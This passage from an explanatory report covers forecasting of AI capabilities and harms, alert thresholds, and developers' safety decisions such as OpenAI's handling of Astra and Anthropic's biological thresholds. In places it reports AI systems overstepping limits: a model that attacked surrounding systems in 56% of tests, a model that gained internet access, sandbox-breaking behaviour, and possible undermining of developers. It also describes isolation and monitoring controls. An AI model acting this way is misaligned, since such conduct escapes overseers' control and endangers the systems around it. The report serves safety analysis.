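| Forecasting Research Institute | Best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey | Yes, the problems change |
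| Forecasting Research Institute | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours (experts) or 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026; still open | Not up to 8 May |
| Sarma and colleagues, on Daniel Kokotajlo | Artificial general intelligence in about 2027 | 2025 | He moved the date to about 2030; still open | No agreed definition |

Most of the capability forecasts were too low. The tournament included three other AI tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these and the Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. On the Olympiad alone, the Brier scores would be 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, both far worse than the score for a forecast of 50%.

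These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because one unexpected improvement in language models could have raised all the scores. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

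One source of error may be relying on a long-run trend when recent growth is faster. Experts may have done this when they forecast METR's 80% horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. That implied a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had found for the whole period since 2019. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

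In virology, some of the error was about what AI could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own expertise, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio, which helped run the comparison, says models first overtook human virologists in February 2024. Forecasters who hadn't seen these results could easily have misjudged current capabilities. Showing people current scores before asking for a forecast would reduce this error.

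The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. LiveCodeBench Pro's hard set had 15 problems at the time, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. One reader pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one problem, for three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number that some model could solve.

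Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that predated reasoning models, and warned that reasoning might make their forecasts too low. On Cybench, the best score that SaferAI used in late 2025 was still below the January forecast. But some models had reached the maximum score by April 2026, while the forecast date for reaching 90% was around December, with a 95% interval starting in April.

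Two of their other forecasts are hard to grade. They expected the best agents to reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, but OpenAI later found faulty tests in the benchmark that might have kept even a perfect programmer from reaching that score. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, they expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That range of nearly eight years honestly reflects their uncertainty, but it helps little in deciding when safeguards must be ready.

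AISI's estimate changed even faster. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the doubling time for some hacking tasks at about eight months. By February 2026, AISI's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI describes its curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction, so the forecasting error was made by anyone who used it to predict.

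AISI had checked whether the February figure depended on any single model. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it left out. This was a useful check on the past data, but it couldn't show whether the next models would follow the same trend. AISI also found that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested earlier, so a forecast that counts only new releases can miss progress within one model.

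How far the new models exceeded the trend is uncertain, because only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

### Dates that moved later

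Some forecasters expected too much, or now think they did. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress. Later that year, he moved his estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) from about 2027 to about 2030.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported that his group's forecast dates had become slightly earlier. The group's original model relied on METR's time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Errors in METR's measurements would therefore carry over into the forecast.

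Members of Metaculus, a forecasting website, also seem to have moved some of their dates for general AI later. Sarma and colleagues describe the site's 2025 forecasts as putting it about five years away, even under definitions that require robotics. By July 2026, the site's date for the first general AI system was October 2032. Over a longer period, though, forecasts on Metaculus and in expert surveys have moved much earlier.

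None of these dates has been tested, because general AI hasn't arrived and people disagree about what would count. A revised date shows that forecasters changed their minds, but it doesn't prove the first date was wrong. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 older AI predictions, which could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

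More specific predictions are easier to check. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions about that year. AI systems had clearly met one by solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several got perfect scores. They had not met a more ambitious one, which required an original text adventure as good as a named favourite and with at least ten hours of play. Mathematical answers are marked to an agreed standard, but the forecaster had to judge the game prediction by taste and consulted two AI models about it.

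### From capability to harm

A correct forecast of a model's abilities can still lead to a wrong forecast of harm, because harm also depends on the other factors in SaferAI's formula, such as the number of attackers. Safeguards and how quickly criminals adopt new tools affect these factors, and test scores measure neither.

Experts in the biosecurity survey expected safeguards to remove most of the risk added by AI. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the second figure fell back to 0.4%. Anyone who forecasts harm therefore also has to forecast what companies and governments will do.

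AI met the virology condition in April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters for the chance of such an outbreak in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the median was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the later median doesn't suggest that forecasters generally accepted the fivefold increase once the condition was met.

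The epidemic forecasts are almost impossible to grade. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%. A 2028 without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.01. Even if the risk never changed, it would take about 57 such years in a row to reach a ratio of 2.

Forecasts can also affect the harm they predict. If a company adds safeguards because of a warning and no attack follows, the warning may look mistaken even if it helped prevent one. A grader would need to know what would have happened without the safeguards. This is one reason to ask for conditional forecasts, one with a given safeguard and one without, although events can test only one of them.

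It is too early to grade any of the forecasts of actual harm described here. The closest substitute is a forecast of how much AI would help inexperienced people in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had equipment but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

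The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict these results:

| Median prediction | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
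| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The specialists had underestimated AI's score on the virology test, but here they overestimated how much AI would help people. A safety team that judged the risk from the test score would have made a similar mistake. o3 had outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their expertise, yet access to leading models made no significant difference to whether novices finished the work.

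The participants' records suggest several reasons. AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Benchmarks don't measure manual skill or whether a novice knows what to ask. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

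AI may still have helped. So few people completed the core tasks that the results are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant.

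People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated the improvement for a typical task at about 1.4 times (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, which they had registered in advance.

The UK government's announcement had said that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. That may be true of other tasks or kinds of help, and newer models may help more than those of mid-2025. But even a trial that found a clear effect would not measure misuse, because someone planning an attack would also have to get the materials, avoid detection and choose to go ahead.

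After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If researchers repeated the trial, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### What the more accurate forecasts had in common

Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial most accurately but did worse than experts on the AI tests in the 2022 tournament. One explanation is that they tend to expect small changes, which makes their forecasts more accurate when people have to do the work and success is rare, but less accurate when scores are rising quickly. Virologists knew far more about laboratory work, yet their median predictions were the least accurate. The groups were small, so their ranking could partly be luck.

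The tournament also compared people with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule across the 38 questions with known answers. Many of these questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's answers and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

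For forecasting AI test scores, a recent trend seems to be a better starting point than a long-term trend or a panel's median forecast. The evidence is thin, since most of the errors come from the same few years, when reasoning models raised many scores at once. If progress slows, forecasts based on recent trends will overestimate it for the same reason that those based on long-term trends recently underestimated it. *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind the recent gains takes up a larger share of computing power.

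A good record on short-term questions is also little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to trust. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

Survey panels and trend extrapolations disagree about when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and this should be settled soon. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. METR measured 3.1 hours in May 2026, which would reach eight hours around the end of October 2026 if it doubled every 4.2 months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven. To grade these forecasts fairly, METR would have to make results on any new tasks comparable with results on the old ones.

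## When should an uncertain indicator trigger action?

A safety team usually has to decide before it knows whether a forecast is right. If it acts on a false warning, it delays a useful product. If it waits for proof, the first attack may come before the safeguards are ready. Better indicators make both mistakes rarer but can't eliminate them, so the team also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to act.

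### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for people such as fruit growers, who must decide whether to pay for protection against a frost that may never come. They should act when:

probability of harm > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would avert

Suppose an AI developer could spend $100 million to delay a release by a month and strengthen its safeguards. If a major attack were otherwise going to happen, the stronger safeguards would avert $20 billion in damage. The delay costs 0.5% of that amount, so the developer should delay if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above 0.5%. Delaying is the right decision even when the probability is just above 0.5% and the delay will prove unnecessary about 199 times out of 200.

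Cheaper actions are worth taking on weaker evidence. If limiting the riskiest features to approved customers cost $10 million and averted half the damage, the ratio would be 0.1%. At a probability of 0.3%, the developer should limit access but not delay the release.

A fruit grower has decades of weather records and knows what the crop would sell for. A developer facing a rare catastrophe has almost no record to check a probability against, as with the epidemic forecasts. Two experts who put the probability at 0.1% and 2% would give the developer opposite advice, and neither could show from experience that the other was wrong.

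The loss is just as hard to agree on. The $20 billion could represent 2,000 deaths at $10 million each, but not everyone accepts that figure, or putting any price on a life. If the possible losses include human extinction, the ratio becomes so small that almost any suspicion would justify action under the rule. The delay also prevents much less harm if a competitor releases an equally capable model without the safeguards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

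People disagree even about the downsides of acting, because a model that helps attackers can also help defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of its models for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Delaying a model costs the company money and leaves its customers without a tool they could use to protect themselves.

Finally, the developer pays for the delay, while other people would suffer most of the damage from an attack. If an attack would cost the developer only $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business, the developer's own ratio is 10%, twenty times the ratio for society. Fines do little to close this gap. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

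### How low should an alert threshold be?

A team can take easy precautions early and save the more demanding ones for stronger evidence. Google DeepMind does this with "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold meant to show that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the framework text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

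The worst case is a model that scores just below the alert threshold in one round of tests and keeps improving until the next. To allow for this, a team can set:

alert threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

Here "time" is the interval between tests plus the time needed to build safeguards. If the safeguards are ready, only the interval between tests counts. A measured capability that doubles every 4 months can grow by a factor of 2.8 (2^1.5) between tests 6 months apart, so the alert threshold must be at or below about 35% of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 89 days, the fastest of METR's estimates, the capability can grow by a factor of 4.1, and the threshold drops to about 24%.

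| Doubling time | Tests every 6 months, safeguards ready | Tests every 6 months, 3 months to build safeguards | Monthly tests, 3 months to build safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 21% | 50% |
| 89 days | 24% | 12% | 39% |

If the team isn't sure which doubling time is right, it can use the shorter one. With six-monthly tests and three months of building, the alert would then come at 12% of the dangerous level. If the capability actually doubled every four months, the team would have about a year left, so the alert would come about three months earlier than needed. That does little harm if the alert only starts preparations, but a lot if it stops a release.

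These margins cover growth but not measurement error. Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 40 hours, and the 35% rule puts the alert threshold at 14 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, below the alert threshold, but its confidence interval reached 66 hours, well past the dangerous level. A team that wants to rule out danger should compare the top of the interval with the alert threshold.

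The team also needs to allow for capabilities its testers miss. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi's review of the framework's first version, argues that no group of testers can match what the internet will get out of a model after release, so developers must account for this when setting thresholds. If users could eventually get 1.5 times as much out of the model as the testers did, an alert at 21% of the dangerous level should move down to 14%.

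The formula assumes steady growth, but capability can jump from one model to the next. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, therefore requires new tests at least every six months and whenever a model uses four times as much *effective compute* as the last one tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Even a fourfold increase may be too large a gap between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A risk could plausibly change within a threefold increase.

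Most importantly, the calculation needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful. A 40-hour task is twice as long as a 20-hour one, but it may not be twice as hard for an AI system. A score of 70% on a hacking test doesn't show twice the ability of a score of 35%, and a model could go from one to the other in a single step. On an index with an arbitrary zero point, such as Epoch AI's, the team should subtract points instead of taking a percentage. If the index rises by 16 points a year and the team tests every six months, the alert should be 8 points below the dangerous level, or lower if safeguards will take time to build.

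### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on an uncertain indicator. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold.

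| | 7 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Critical |
| Test results | Internal evaluations from the previous few days, with no scores published | 100% on ExploitBench, and much better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 recently disclosed flaws |
| Expert evidence | Assessments, with no details | Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks |
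| Decision | Pause Astra work that lacked stricter security | Release Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group |

OpenAI built the test with 20 recent flaws because Astra's training data might have included the answers to ExploitBench. The expert assessments were closer to the definition of Critical than either test because they used real, well-protected software.

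The August statement immediately led OpenAI to isolate its testing environments, restrict Astra's access to networks and tools, and begin monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

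On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

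OpenAI later attributed the two-week pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model, so not all of this was a response to Astra's test results. Without the break-in, "cannot rule out" might have led to a much smaller slowdown.

To justify the release, OpenAI also cited evidence about its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. These are key control indicators, but OpenAI had not said in advance what values would be good enough, so readers can tell that Astra did better than Sol but not whether it did well enough for a Critical model.

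OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out" 25 days before the September verdict, and during that time it put stronger controls around a model that it later judged to be Critical. One correct alarm doesn't show how often such alarms would be false. But the August precautions were mostly reversible, and under the cost-loss rule a team should accept many false alarms when the burden of acting is small compared with the harm.

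OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and its framework has no level between High and Critical. A published alert threshold between the two could have provided an earlier warning, and some of the security work might have started before Astra's results came in.

"Cannot rule out" also becomes less useful as models improve. A team can rule out a dangerous ability if a model fails easier tasks that the ability would require, even when testers try hard to help it succeed. The team can no longer do this once models saturate the tests, as they now have with ExploitBench. Every later model would then trigger the same alarm, and the developer would need another way to decide which ones it could safely train and release.

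### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic assesses chemical and biological risks against two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In November 2026 it released the same model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that the system card, the safety report published with the models, concluded that they had not reached CB-2.

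Anthropic still restricts the model's use in biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and that organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. This suggests that Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached, or at least not ruled out. It had already released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

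Two thresholds let Anthropic take precautions against the more familiar danger without treating the model as capable of the worse one. With Astra, OpenAI acted on its upper level before it was sure the model had reached it. For CB-2, Anthropic instead judged the evidence good enough to say the model had not reached the threshold.

That evidence was mixed. In an exercise with expert teams, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged whether an idea was new. thezvi agrees with the verdict but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, outsiders can see that the model's help has grown by nearly 80% on one measure, but not how close it is to the threshold.

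### Fixed numbers or safety cases?

One option is for a company to promise, before it has a finished product to sell, that it will stop at a certain score. This gives outsiders something to check. SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks describes what happens without such limits. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Several also judge their risks relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own. Readers will at least notice if a company raises an explicit limit it has published.

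Fixed numerical limits go out of date quickly, though. A limit of 90% on ExploitBench would have been demanding for earlier models, but it couldn't distinguish Astra from a more dangerous model. A fixed limit also misses problems that nobody expected when setting it. ITHome (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited access to the internet. That incident prompted the pause, which no test score would have triggered.

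The main alternative is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers. A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. With a model like Astra, the developer can no longer make the first argument about hacking, so it has to rely on the other two.

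OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company now uses safety cases. A model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and keeps the model off the live internet. As people give the model more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

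This approach can adapt to each model, but OpenAI acknowledges its limits. In September, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. OpenAI also writes in its November account that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions, which is the kind of wording SaferAI criticises.

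A safety case is also only as good as its claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of misbehaving models with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Some of Anthropic's claims are instead backups in case others fail, which strengthens the argument unless one mistake undermines several claims at once.

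A company is sometimes wrong about a basic fact, such as whether its filters are on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic then downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. A simple control indicator, such as the share of conversations that pass through a working filter, could have revealed this mistake, whereas a fixed threshold for the model's knowledge of biology would not have.

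Critics also worry that a company can adjust its argument to get the answer it wants. Anthropic's August report changed the thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated research, although METR had just estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast. thezvi thinks Anthropic could not have been confident in that decision. METR's estimate was for a more advanced internal model, so it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, but thezvi considers the two models reasonably close.

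Outside assessors could make safety cases easier to check. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations access to internal models, data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will test claims including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that the company could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Partly because of this, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised, though it welcomes the programme overall.

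A company can combine numerical thresholds with safety arguments. Under METR's template, benchmark scores determine when a developer must start its more demanding tests. An outside organisation must then approve the developer's safety case before the developer trains a leading model further. The developer can change the threshold scores, but a committee has to approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer has to publish it in a log. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it has to stop developing more capable models until it can.
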